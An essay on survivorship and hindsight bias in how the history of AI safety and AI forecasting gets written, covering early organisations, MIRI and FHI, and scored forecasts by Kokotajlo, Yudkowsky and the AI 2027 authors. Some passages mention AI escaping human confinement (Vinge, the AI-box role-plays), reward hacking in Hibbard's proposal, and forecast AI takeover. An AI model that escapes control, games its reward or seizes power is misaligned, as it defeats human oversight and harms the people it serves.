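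The same few people tend to receive both praise and blame. *OpenAI mojo*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, credits OpenAI's early success to the taste of six named people, including Christiano and Amodei. In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler wants outsiders to re-examine potentially every major decision involving Christiano or Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Ngo says he singled out Christiano for never publicly criticising OpenAI because Christiano was the most influential, although most of OpenAI's alignment researchers, including Ngo, had done no better. He later told readers that he had focused on a few people partly because good leaders make it easier for others to improve. This is a sensible reason to address leaders, but not evidence that they caused what happened.

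Writers can also blame the wrong person. In his biography of Hassabis, Sebastian Mallaby named Christiano, Amodei and Irving among those who favoured the aggressive scaling that set off the AI race. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo's understanding is that he argued against it inside OpenAI. Emails or minutes from 2018 could confirm this, but the company has not published any.

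Ngo thanks Christiano for writing down so much of his thinking, and notes that other people shaped events in ways that are harder to trace. Around 2018 Amodei argued for scaling in a long document he never released, so his critics have much less of his reasoning from those years to quote against him.

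## Early warnings and organisations that left little trace

Histories of RLHF leave out many contributors, but the method is famous, so anyone can find their names on the papers. People whose whole project came to nothing are much harder to find. Without them for comparison, we can't tell whether the famous founders did anything differently.

A fair comparison needs a rule for inclusion that doesn't depend on how things turned out. One simple rule is to take every row that the *Timeline of AI safety* labels "Organization" or "Project" and dates between 1993 and 2015. This gives 13 organisations and 5 projects. The timeline doesn't give a starting budget for any of them, so the resources in the table come mostly from other records. The last column, a rough measure of visibility, shows whether the compilers named the organisation or project in their short summaries of each period and of each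 year since 2013.

| Start | Attempt | Aim | Early resources | Later history | In the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute | Create a friendly, self-improving AI | Small donations | Renamed MIRI; turned to safety research, then policy | Yes |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | Study big-picture questions | Pay for a few people for three years | Closed in 2024 | Yes |
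| 2009 | LessWrong | Discuss rationality | Yudkowsky's earlier posts | Continues | Yes |
| 2010 | DeepMind | Build AGI | About $2 million | Bought by Google in 2014 | No |
| 2010 | Vicarious | Build AI | Not stated | Bought by Alphabet in 2022 | No |
| 2011 | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Study global catastrophes | Not stated | Continues | Yes |
| 2011 | Google Brain | Research deep learning | Google's backing | Merged with DeepMind in 2023 | No |
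| 2011 | Oxford programme on future technology | Study the effects of new technology | Not stated | Unclear | No |
| 2011–13 | Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy | Rank causes by impact | One man's website | Unclear | No |
| 2013 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Study extinction risks | Not stated | Continues | Yes |
| 2013 | Foundational Research Institute | Study how to reduce suffering | Not stated | Renamed Center on Long-Term Risk | Yes |
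| 2014 | Future of Life Institute | Steer powerful technologies | Up to $100,000 a year | Continues | Yes |
| 2014 | AI Impacts | Study AI trends | Money channelled through MIRI | Continues | Yes |
| 2014 | One Hundred Year Study on AI | Study AI's effects for a century | A home at Stanford | Continues | No |
| 2014 | Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum | Discuss technical research | Run by MIRI | Replaced by the Alignment Forum | Yes |
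| 2015 | Strategic AI Research Centre | Study AI policy | $1.5 million grant | Unclear | No |
| 2015 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Study the future of AI | Leverhulme Trust grant | Continues | Yes |
| 2015 | OpenAI | Build AI that benefits everyone | $1 billion announced, far less paid | Continues | Yes |

Eight of the 18 organisations still seem to be operating under their original names. Two changed their names, larger companies bought or merged with three, and a successor replaced one. Only the Future of Humanity Institute definitely closed, and the fate of the other three is unclear.

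Only one of the 18 entries is certain to have closed, a suspiciously low number for a list made up largely of small non-profits and websites. This is probably because the compilers were looking back. They say they tried to include a row for each organisation's launch, using its website history or public announcements when they had no exact date, but they give no similar rule for closures. A group that dissolved in 2006 and took down its website was unlikely to make the list.

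The summaries name 11 of the 18 but omit DeepMind, one of the best-known AI laboratories in the world. The last column therefore measures visibility within one community's history rather than general fame.

The timeline also has no row for the 2008–09 panel of AI researchers that Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman chaired, for a 2004 Singularity Institute campaign, or for Leverage Research, a group with ties to the same community. But it has three rows for the occasions when Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a human guard into releasing it.

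### Vinge's warning and Hibbard's proposal

Some early warnings came from individuals writing without an organisation behind them. In March 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave a talk at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create intelligence greater than their own within about thirty years, and listed human extinction among the possible results.

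He did not think anyone could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined at home by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A prisoner could spend ten years planning an escape while the captors had about five minutes to notice. He also doubted that rules built into the machine would help, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour. He thought a ban would only ensure that somebody else built it first.

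Vinge therefore looked for a gentler route, which he called intelligence amplification. He wanted researchers to use computers to make people cleverer, and suggested chess tournaments for teams of humans and machines, better software for group work, and direct links between nerves and electronics. He had hoped this would be clearly safer but admitted he wasn't sure, since it might create "a rather sinister elite".

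People remembered the warning and mostly forgot the programme. Yudkowsky's institute and its annual conference both took their names from the Singularity, Vinge's word for the event. The programme had no budget or staff, but it's hard to say it failed. Vinge noted that companies were already working hard on portable access to computer networks because it would be profitable, and they went on to carry out that part of his plan whether or not they had heard of him.

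Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then use what these machines learned as the basic values of a more intelligent machine, rewarding it for human happiness and punishing it for unhappiness. Hibbard warned against using average happiness as the measure, since that might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He also wanted the law to require such values, much as it requires safety features in cars.

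Hibbard's proposal, published 16 years before Christiano and colleagues' paper, looks a little like RLHF, since one system learns to judge how people feel and its judgements train another. But he offered no algorithm or experiment, and he wanted to fix the machine's idea of happiness in advance, an approach that worked poorly in the 2017 experiments. Calling him the method's forgotten inventor would therefore be an exaggeration.

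Publishing his proposal saved it from being forgotten, but within AI safety Hibbard became known mainly as an example of a mistake. In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that quoted the proposal as a technical failure, and he returned to it in a later essay, *Magical Categories*. He objected that a machine trained to value smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning in general with one kind of neural network. Yudkowsky (2006) replied that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that the chapter singled Hibbard out because he had published his.

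Hibbard later found a different error himself. Hibbard (2012) explained in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that the machine could get more reward by altering people to make them easier to satisfy. He said one of his newer papers had replaced the idea.

By then Hibbard was more worried about politics. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he told Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director, that he was more afraid of a machine that served its rich and powerful owners perfectly than of one that misunderstood human values. He wanted a public movement like those for civil rights and consumer safety. He had written letters to the *New York Times*, but admitted that he had "not been very effective in reaching the broader culture". An account of early warnings that covers only runaway machines would omit this warning even if its author had heard of Hibbard.

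### The Singularity Institute before it was known

The Singularity Institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but most of its first projects are gone. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky published a "Plan to Singularity" in January 2000, and large parts of it were declared obsolete that September, five weeks after the institute's founding. In 2001 the institute began developing Flare, its own programming language for AI, which it cancelled in 2003.

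The institute still intended to build the world's first artificial general intelligence, as Tyler Emerson, its executive director since March 2004, told supporters in *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson 2004). He reported that the design was nearly complete but that much theoretical work remained on making the machine friendly. He also said the institute would not start building until it had proved the result would be good for humanity. The development team had two confirmed members so far, including Yudkowsky.

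The institute was also looking for donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts, which would pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary, and one supporter had pledged $2,000. The donations it listed for March and April total about $9,000, of which $7,000 came from Edwin Evans. Anyone reading the bulletin in 2004 would have had little reason to expect the institute to outlast its rivals.

That summer the institute tried to use the release of *I, Robot*, a film based on Isaac Asimov's robot stories that was opening on 16 July, to reach a larger audience. Asimov had invented three laws to stop robots from harming people, and the institute wanted to explain why such laws would not make a real AI safe. Emerson (2004), in *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, promised a website with articles, a blog, weekly polls and a reading list. In May he had asked for volunteers to design the site,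 write for it and help it rank well in search engines.

The MIRI timeline omits the campaign but includes the first version of the institute's Wikipedia page, created the same year. We can't tell whether the campaign achieved anything without records of who visited the site and which visitors later joined the field. A campaign tied to a film's release was likely to fade quickly, and the institute soon had better opportunities. It moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and the next winter Peter Thiel led a $100,000 challenge to match its donations.

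Emerson is nearly as forgotten as his campaign. According to the MIRI timeline, he launched the Singularity Summit, the conference where DeepMind's founders met Thiel in 2010. If Yudkowsky deserves some credit for DeepMind because he made an introduction there, Emerson deserves some for starting the event. In the same timeline, which covers Yudkowsky's institute, Yudkowsky is listed as the founder of the blog Overcoming Bias, but according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, on the same website, the economist Robin Hanson started it. At least one of these accounts is incomplete.

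The institute never built its AI, so it failed at the aim it stated in 2004, and it changed its official mission in 2007. But its conference brought founders and funders together, and its forum, LessWrong, became a place to recruit people. In 2009 the institute reported that many participants in its visiting fellowship had first discovered it through LessWrong.

### The panel that never published its final report

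The researchers on the 2008–09 panel had little in common with the volunteers around the Singularity Institute. Horvitz was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The 25 listed participants in its *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* include Andrew Ng, who soon helped start Google Brain, and Peter Stone, one of the two researchers behind TAMER.

After months of emails and calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the conference centre in California where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The chairs wanted a report as clear as the biologists'. But in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) offered only an interim report that August and said the final one had not yet been issued. Three years later a book reprinted it as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and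 Selman, 2012), so the final version had probably been abandoned.

The panel took some risks seriously. It discussed malicious software that might study people for long periods before acting against them, who is liable when an autonomous system does harm, and machines that seem to care about people but feel nothing. But it was sceptical that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, and the group that considered this recommended telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

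That recommendation may help explain why the panel is missing from the timeline. People who write the history of AI safety tend to look for those who warned of danger, and this panel wanted to calm fears. At least one reader of LessWrong, whose users were unusually interested in the subject, missed the report when it came out and later found it through a discussion on another site.

The panel did lead to later work, though. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, explained that many of its questions were too large for a single meeting, so he proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford, which accepted it in June 2014. A new panel would report every five years. The research agenda attached to the 2015 open letter also mentions the AAAI panel as an earlier effort. The timeline lists the Stanford study and the letter but not the earlier panel.

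In his talk *Intelligence Explosion*, about five years after the meeting, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no urgent need to act and had thought the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. His account agrees with the report written at the time, so hindsight probably hasn't distorted it much. He said many AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. If he was right, improvements in the technology did more to make researchers worry than warnings from famous people did. But this was his impression of his colleagues, not the result of a survey.

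### When famous institutes fail

Well-known organisations also fail, and some admit it. From 2013 MIRI concentrated on the mathematics of making AI safe. It began new lines of research in 2017, decided in 2018 to keep much of its work secret by default, and in 2020 received its largest grant up to then, $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy. That December MIRI told its supporters that the research begun in 2017 had largely failed. It has since put more effort into policy, and in 2024 it launched a team to work on technical questions of AI governance.

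MIRI's verdict is believable because it had donors to keep and little to gain from admitting failure. But the secrecy means outsiders can't easily check whether the ideas were wrong or just needed more time, and another group could spend years trying the same thing.

The verdict also leaves out some of what MIRI did. MIRI's defenders say that it accounted for about half of the thinking about AI alignment until around 2018, ran workshops, and published explanations that academics could cite. The figure of half is a guess by people who liked the work. Still, a research programme can fail while training people who succeed elsewhere, which a funder who counted only solved problems would miss.

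The Future of Humanity Institute lasted 19 years and closed for different reasons. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, it began with enough money to pay a few people for three years, and Bostrom looked for bright people willing to work without an established method. In its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, the institute blamed growing administrative obstacles in Oxford's philosophy faculty. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

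This is the institute's side of the dispute, and the faculty's emails might support a different account. But if the statement is even roughly right, the closure is weak evidence about the quality of the research. The institute had also helped to start other work by then, including a programme on AI governance that began in 2017 and later became a separate centre.

The institute also had someone to write its history. Sandberg (2024) called his final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an epitaph and warned readers that it was neither unbiased nor complete. By contrast, the cancelled programming language Flare got only a few lines in a timeline.

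### What goes wrong when failures are missing

Jerker Denrell, an organisational theorist, explained the problem in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn by watching other organisations, but the ones they can watch have survived, and books and newspapers tend to cover the most successful of those. Denrell called this the undersampling of failure and argued that it can make risky practices look good even if they have no effect on average performance.

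Suppose cautious organisations always break even, while half the bold ones gain $10 million and the other half lose $10 million and go bankrupt. Both groups break even on average. But only the bold organisations that made money are left to study, so anyone comparing the survivors will conclude that bold organisations do better.

According to Krakovsky (2004), Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell realised that people also need these qualities to "fail spectacularly", because an unpersuasive person with a bad idea gives up before losing much money. Emerson's 2004 bulletin describes plenty of persistence, but so would the bulletins of groups that disappeared.

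With more realistic numbers, the bias can be large even when boldness really does help. Imagine 2,000 attempts to reduce the risks of AI, half of them bold and half cautious, with these results:

| | Famous | Surviving but obscure | Vanished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 30 | 70 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Cautious | 10 | 590 | 400 | 1,000 |

A reader of biographies sees the 40 famous attempts and notices that three-quarters of them were bold. A more careful researcher also looks up the obscure survivors. She finds that 30 of the 100 surviving bold attempts became famous, compared with 10 of the 600 cautious ones, so bold attempts look 18 times as likely to become famous. Only someone with records of every attempt can see that the real chances were 3% and 1%, and that nine in ten bold attempts vanished, compared with four in ten cautious ones. The researcher's result is still badly misleading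 because the cases she added were also survivors.

Boldness may still be the better choice. Suppose a famous attempt is worth 1, an obscure survivor is worth *v*, and a vanished one is worth nothing. The average bold attempt is worth 0.03 + 0.07*v*, and the average cautious one 0.01 + 0.59*v*, so boldness is better if *v* is less than 1/26. A funder who thinks that nearly all the good comes from a few great successes could see the full table and still back bold attempts. But she would also have to count any harm the vanished attempts did, such as speeding up a race to build dangerous AI.

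Denrell told Krakovsky that even when people know as much about a failure as about a success, they call the same behaviour visionary if it worked and reckless if it did not. A writer could apply either word to the Singularity Institute's 2004 plan to build the first AGI, depending on which of its later results they have in mind.

### Attempts nobody recorded

The imaginary table can't be filled in from the 18 attempts on the list. The compilers chose recent publications partly for their influence, so adding publications to the register would favour successful ones even more. The list also leaves out people whose attempts never got a name or a website, such as a student who spent a year on the problem and then gave up, and most of the roughly 260 unsuccessful applicants to the 2015 grant round.

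A second list, made from different records, would give some idea of how many attempts are missing. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, put them back, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose a search of old American tax filings and mailing lists turned up 12 organisations and projects, and six of them were also among the 18 here. That would suggest that the first list includes about half of all such attempts, and that the total is about 36. But this estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, and obscure attempts are likely to be missing from both, so the true total would probably be higher.

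Even with a complete list, we would not know which of the survivors had succeeded. A company that makes something nobody wants eventually runs out of money, but an AI safety project depends on donors, who can't easily see whether it has made the world safer. It can attract users, citations and grants, and its founders may sincerely believe it is going well, even if it is working on a problem that hardly matters or has a solution that would not work. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy has said on a podcast that he has to live with the possibility that his overall effect will be negative. He thought the odds for people in AI were generally worse than 51 to 49.

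This kind of failure adds another bias to the one Denrell described. At least some people, such as creditors, could see that his vanished companies had failed. In AI safety, some failed organisations may still be open, well funded and widely regarded as successes.

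## Forecasters who were judged right afterwards

People who doubt that AI safety's leading figures achieved much often grant that those figures foresaw more than others did. The favourite example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who posted *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the next five years of AI, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it one year at a time, describing 2022, then assuming it had happened and describing 2023, and so on. He attached no probabilities to the story, which was the most realistic one he could come up with.

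In April 2025, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in an earlier scenario. Alexander then listed some exceptions. The scenario predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that had not happened. Alexander was introducing a new scenario that he had helped Kokotajlo write, so he had a reason to praise the old one.

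### Scoring the 2021 scenario

A fuller count, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), covers the years 2022 to 2024. The grader picked out 35 statements that could reasonably pass for predictions, with these results:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Kokotajlo's story got 19 of 35 predictions right, which is impressive given how detailed it was, though the share it got right fell from seven in nine for the first year to seven in 16 for the third. The grader particularly admired three predictions: that AI companies' revenue in 2023 would repay the cost of training within about a year, that models in 2024 would not be substantially bigger than those of the year before, and that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. The worst misses were the predictions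 that chatbot growth would slow in 2024 as the hype faded and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. Kokotajlo was generally better at predicting technology than society, and if anything he underestimated AI.

The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a co-author of Kokotajlo's next scenario. A stricter grader could have scored a few statements differently. For instance, Kokotajlo mentions political campaigns "in the lead-up to Harris' election" in 2024. Kamala Harris ran that year but lost, so the statement might count as half right or wrong, depending on how strict the grader is.

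The predictions for the last two years of the story are just as mixed. Kokotajlo wrote that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before answering, which describes today's reasoning models well. He also expected the internet to split into territories with their own censorship and propaganda, including a "Christian Coalition" built by Mormons, with its own email and social network. In 2025 he admitted that "the thing with the Mormons totally didn't happen", but suggested, half joking, that things might still be on track because Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had started Truth Social. If those count as evidence for the prediction, it's hard to say what would have counted as a miss. Kokotajlo has since reviewed the whole essay in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

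He left his boldest prediction out of the post. In a later comment, he explained that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. He had noticed that readers who expected advanced AI to be 20 years away found the published story plausible, and he wanted to make clear that he had not meant it to depict slow progress. The graders have therefore been checking the years that people with very different expectations could agree on. His success there is some evidence for the way he thinks about AI, but weaker evidence for his takeover prediction.

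### The scenarios nobody scored

Kokotajlo expected people to find faults in his story with hindsight, and he challenged them to produce an equally detailed but more accurate one that they had written in 2021. The challenge is fair because anyone who writes down dozens of checkable statements will get some wrong, while a critic who wrote nothing down has no mistakes to find.

But we also need to know how many other people tried. Kokotajlo wrote the story for a two-day online workshop in June 2021, which he organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts. According to AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), the organisation had run two small workshops and had no systematic way to choose an unbiased set of scenarios. It published only some of the results. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021) explains that the compilers generally added a story to the public collection if they found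 it plausible or evocative enough, and that many entries were unfinished. The compilers last updated the page in October 2021, so at least they didn't choose stories because they had come true.

Nobody seems to have gone back to score the other vignettes, and some would be impossible to score. One reader replied to the announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, with a short story about a future in which AI-made ideologies overrun the universities, neighbours fight small civil wars, and society struggles to make chips as good as the old ones. The story has no dates, so it can't yet be shown to be wrong. Kokotajlo liked Paul Christiano's stories of AI disaster but complained that they lacked dates too. Of the posts that link to the workshop announcement, Kokotajlo's has 596 points on LessWrong and the next has 155. Some of the votes for his post probably came after people had decided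 he was right.

### Yudkowsky's misses

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been making predictions for much longer, and he founded an institute because of them. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel published a list of Yudkowsky's predictions that had failed or looked overconfident. Around 1999 Yudkowsky thought that advanced nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) would probably arrive by 2010 and wipe out humanity. In 2001 his institute's best guess was that its own AI would surpass human intelligence around 2008 or 2010. In 2008 he was very confident that a small project could suddenly reach superintelligence without much computing power. Garfinkel argued that people should therefore give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more weight than those of other established researchers.

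He also acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples. He later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed a bad impression of Yudkowsky's record, and written down the examples that came to mind first. He realised this was probably a biased sample but didn't want to spend the time on a full accounting.

A list of misses doesn't show how often a forecaster is right, and neither does a list of hits. Suppose a forecaster has made 100 predictions and half of them came true. An admirer can publish the ten best hits and a critic the ten worst misses, and both lists will be accurate. Each could have published the same list if the forecaster had been right 20 times or 80. Garfinkel's list can still refute the claim, which he says he kept encountering, that Yudkowsky is nearly always right.

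Critics replied that most researchers avoid such posts only because they have never made a big claim. In a new field, they argued, anyone with original ideas will have a mixed record, and such people are useful mainly for showing others what to take seriously. One critic added that, in hindsight, people fail to see how many foolish things they would have said in Yudkowsky's place. Others thought it unfair to hold a prediction from his youth against him, likening it to a bad school essay.

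Garfinkel answered that few young people build an organisation around their school essays, and that the old prediction of imminent extinction looks a lot like the current one. He agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but thought originality was a poor guide to whether the risk is 5% or 99%, because one way to be early is to be too confident. Both sides have a point, since originality matters more to a funder choosing which new subject to explore, and accurate probabilities matter more to a government deciding how much to sacrifice.

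Old forecasts can also look worse in hindsight than they were. Muehlhauser (2016), by then at Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources for famous failed forecasts about AI. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Another pioneer, Herbert Simon, did write in 1960 that machines would be able within twenty years to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in some kinds of manual work, problem-solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser still concluded that some early researchers had been far too optimistic.

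### "The AI people have been right a lot"

In 2026, people on the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether "the AI people have been right a lot". A former journalist argued that they had. He had gone to an effective altruism conference in 2015 and been dismayed to find everyone talking about AI. He then wrote an article complaining that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting people from global poverty. He now thinks he was obviously wrong and has much more trust in the people who worried about AI.

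He recalls meeting Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of Anthropic's AI; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. He admits that he doesn't remember everyone he met, and he has had much more reason to remember these three than anyone who bet a career on an idea that went nowhere. He also says that Askell and Shlegeris weren't yet working on AI safety full-time.

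Part of his argument doesn't depend on this sample. He says his mistake was to dismiss the possibility that AI would matter enormously, and one large event is enough to show that he shouldn't have. But to trust a whole community's next prediction, he would need to know how often its members are wrong. He mentions one group of futurists, the Extropians, whose speculation went badly.

He also praises the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose predictions for 2025 were very accurate. But her older, long-range forecast could just as easily put her on a list of misses. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes an analysis of that forecast. She had assumed that AI algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the true figure was about 200%. According to the same analysis, her estimates of company spending and the price of computing were close.

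Others in the debate accepted that the community had been right about where AI was heading but doubted that it had made AI any safer, and a good forecast is not evidence that it did.

### What people remember expecting

Anyone judging an old forecast has to work out how surprising it was at the time, and people do this badly once they know the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the background. He also told four other groups how the war had ended, giving each group a different outcome. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the background.

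The students who knew no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, and those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding figures were 21% and 38%. At most one of the four endings was true, so recognising good evidence can't fully explain why students found an ending more predictable after hearing it. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but they still couldn't ignore it.

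Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested people's memory of their own forecasts in *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975). Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the students to recall the probabilities they had given. Most remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. This was true of about two-thirds of those asked within a couple of weeks and 84% of those asked after three to six months.

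Kokotajlo's dated post preserves what he predicted, but readers can still misjudge how hard it was to predict. The grader who scored his 35 statements also rated each one's difficulty, from 1 for common knowledge to 5 for something with no trend behind it. The grader did this in 2025, when it was hard to remember a world where almost nobody had talked to a chatbot. Hindsight probably made some of Kokotajlo's correct predictions look easier than they were, so correcting for it would raise his score. Difficulty ratings from several AI researchers in 2021 would have avoided this problem, but nobody collected them.

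### The lucky forecaster

Suppose 200 people each make ten predictions about AI. Every prediction has a 5% chance of coming true, independently of the others, and nobody has any skill. The chance that a particular person gets three or more right is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ − 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 1.2%.

If each of the 200 forecasters has a 1.15% chance of calling three long shots correctly, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9885²⁰⁰, or about 90%. Journalists will then interview that forecaster, and people will forget the others. Lists such as *2025 in AI predictions* preserve a few of them. One person on that list predicted that AI would score 75% on a very hard exam by the end of 2025, but the best score by then was 37.2%.

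The more people make forecasts, the more likely it is that someone succeeds by luck. With ten forecasters instead of 200, the chance that any of them gets three hits falls to about 11%. This makes luck a less likely explanation for Kokotajlo's success, because few people seem to have written dated, detailed scenarios in 2021. Many of his statements also had much more than a 5% chance of coming true, so he should be compared with other informed people rather than with blind chance. But the pool should include everyone who would now be famous if their forecast had come true, and many more people than the workshop's participants were making claims about AI.

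Suppose one of the 200 has real skill, and each of her predictions has a 30% chance of coming true. She has a 62% chance of getting three or more right. On average, more than two of the others will also do so by luck, so someone with three hits has only about a 21% chance of being the skilled forecaster. If that person makes ten new predictions and again gets at least three right, the chance rises to about 94%. The second result is so informative because the forecaster was chosen before it was known.

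Predictions about AI are rarely independent. Someone who expects fast progress will predict better chatbots, higher revenue, a chip shortage and worried governments, and these tend to come true together. If 200 forecasters each made ten predictions that would either all come true or all fail, with a 5% chance of coming true, about ten forecasters would have perfect records. Many of the people who worried about AI in 2015 made much the same prediction, that AI would soon become very powerful. They all look wise now, but their shared success is closer to one correct prediction than to hundreds.

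Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang showed that correctly predicting an extreme outcome can be a sign of poor judgment. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), they studied economists' forecasts of growth, inflation and other figures, which the *Wall Street Journal* collected every six months. They counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. The economists who were right about extreme outcomes most often tended to be the least accurate overall. Two laboratory experiments gave similar results.

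Someone who correctly predicts a rare event may still have poor judgement, because people with poor judgement make more extreme forecasts. If booms come one year in 20, someone who predicts a boom every year will predict all of them but be wrong 95% of the time. A more careful forecaster will miss some. Anyone who asks only who saw the last boom coming will choose the person who predicts one every year.

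Denrell and Fang's result is a reason for caution about Yudkowsky, whose best-known forecasts are extreme. It applies less to Kokotajlo's 2021 post, where anyone can count both the hits and the misses. The result doesn't show that extreme forecasts are wrong, since extreme events do happen and the average of cautious opinions will miss them.

### Predictions fixed in advance

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues listed "previous forecasting successes" among the grounds for their new scenario in *AI 2027* (2025), in which AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence within a few years. This time they included many numbers that they could check later. When they checked in early 2026, they found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace they had predicted (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

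Some of their predictions clearly missed. They expected AI to score 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. They also expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. Unlike Garfinkel or the former journalist, they couldn't choose which examples to count after seeing the results, because they had already published their predictions.

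The authors could still choose how to combine the predictions. Averaging by category put progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower, less flattering figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought less important.

On another measure, the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time, they found that progress was at 66% of the pace on the graph they had originally shared, but at 104% of the pace of a typical run of their model. They said the graph contained an error. That may be true, but readers in 2025 had only seen the graph, and the forecast was much too fast if judged by the graph and almost perfect if judged by the model run. When a reader of the AI Futures Project blog asked about AI that keeps learning after its release, one of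 the forecasters replied that they had predicted this for 2027, not 2025. He was probably right, but it would be better if forecasters didn't have to decide what their own predictions meant.

The average also hides the prediction that matters most to the story, which is how much AI would speed up AI research. A critic pointed out that by the authors' own estimate, the speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. The claims about whether AI will share human values are nearly impossible to grade until something goes wrong.

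An outside grader can avoid some of these problems. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted AGI by 2027. The grader judged three of the essay's main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to call, and said in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

An even better test gives many people the same questions before anyone knows the answers, so nobody can look good by choosing easier ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of this kind. According to the AI Futures Project, the participants slightly overestimated the score on the software test, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Cotra reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence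 that she had made the same two kinds of mistake.

How well forecasters score also depends on the period being judged. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world politics, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. The company heads may understand AI best, but they also have products to sell, and people who always predict fast progress will score well whenever progress is fast. We would learn more from how the same groups did during a slowdown.

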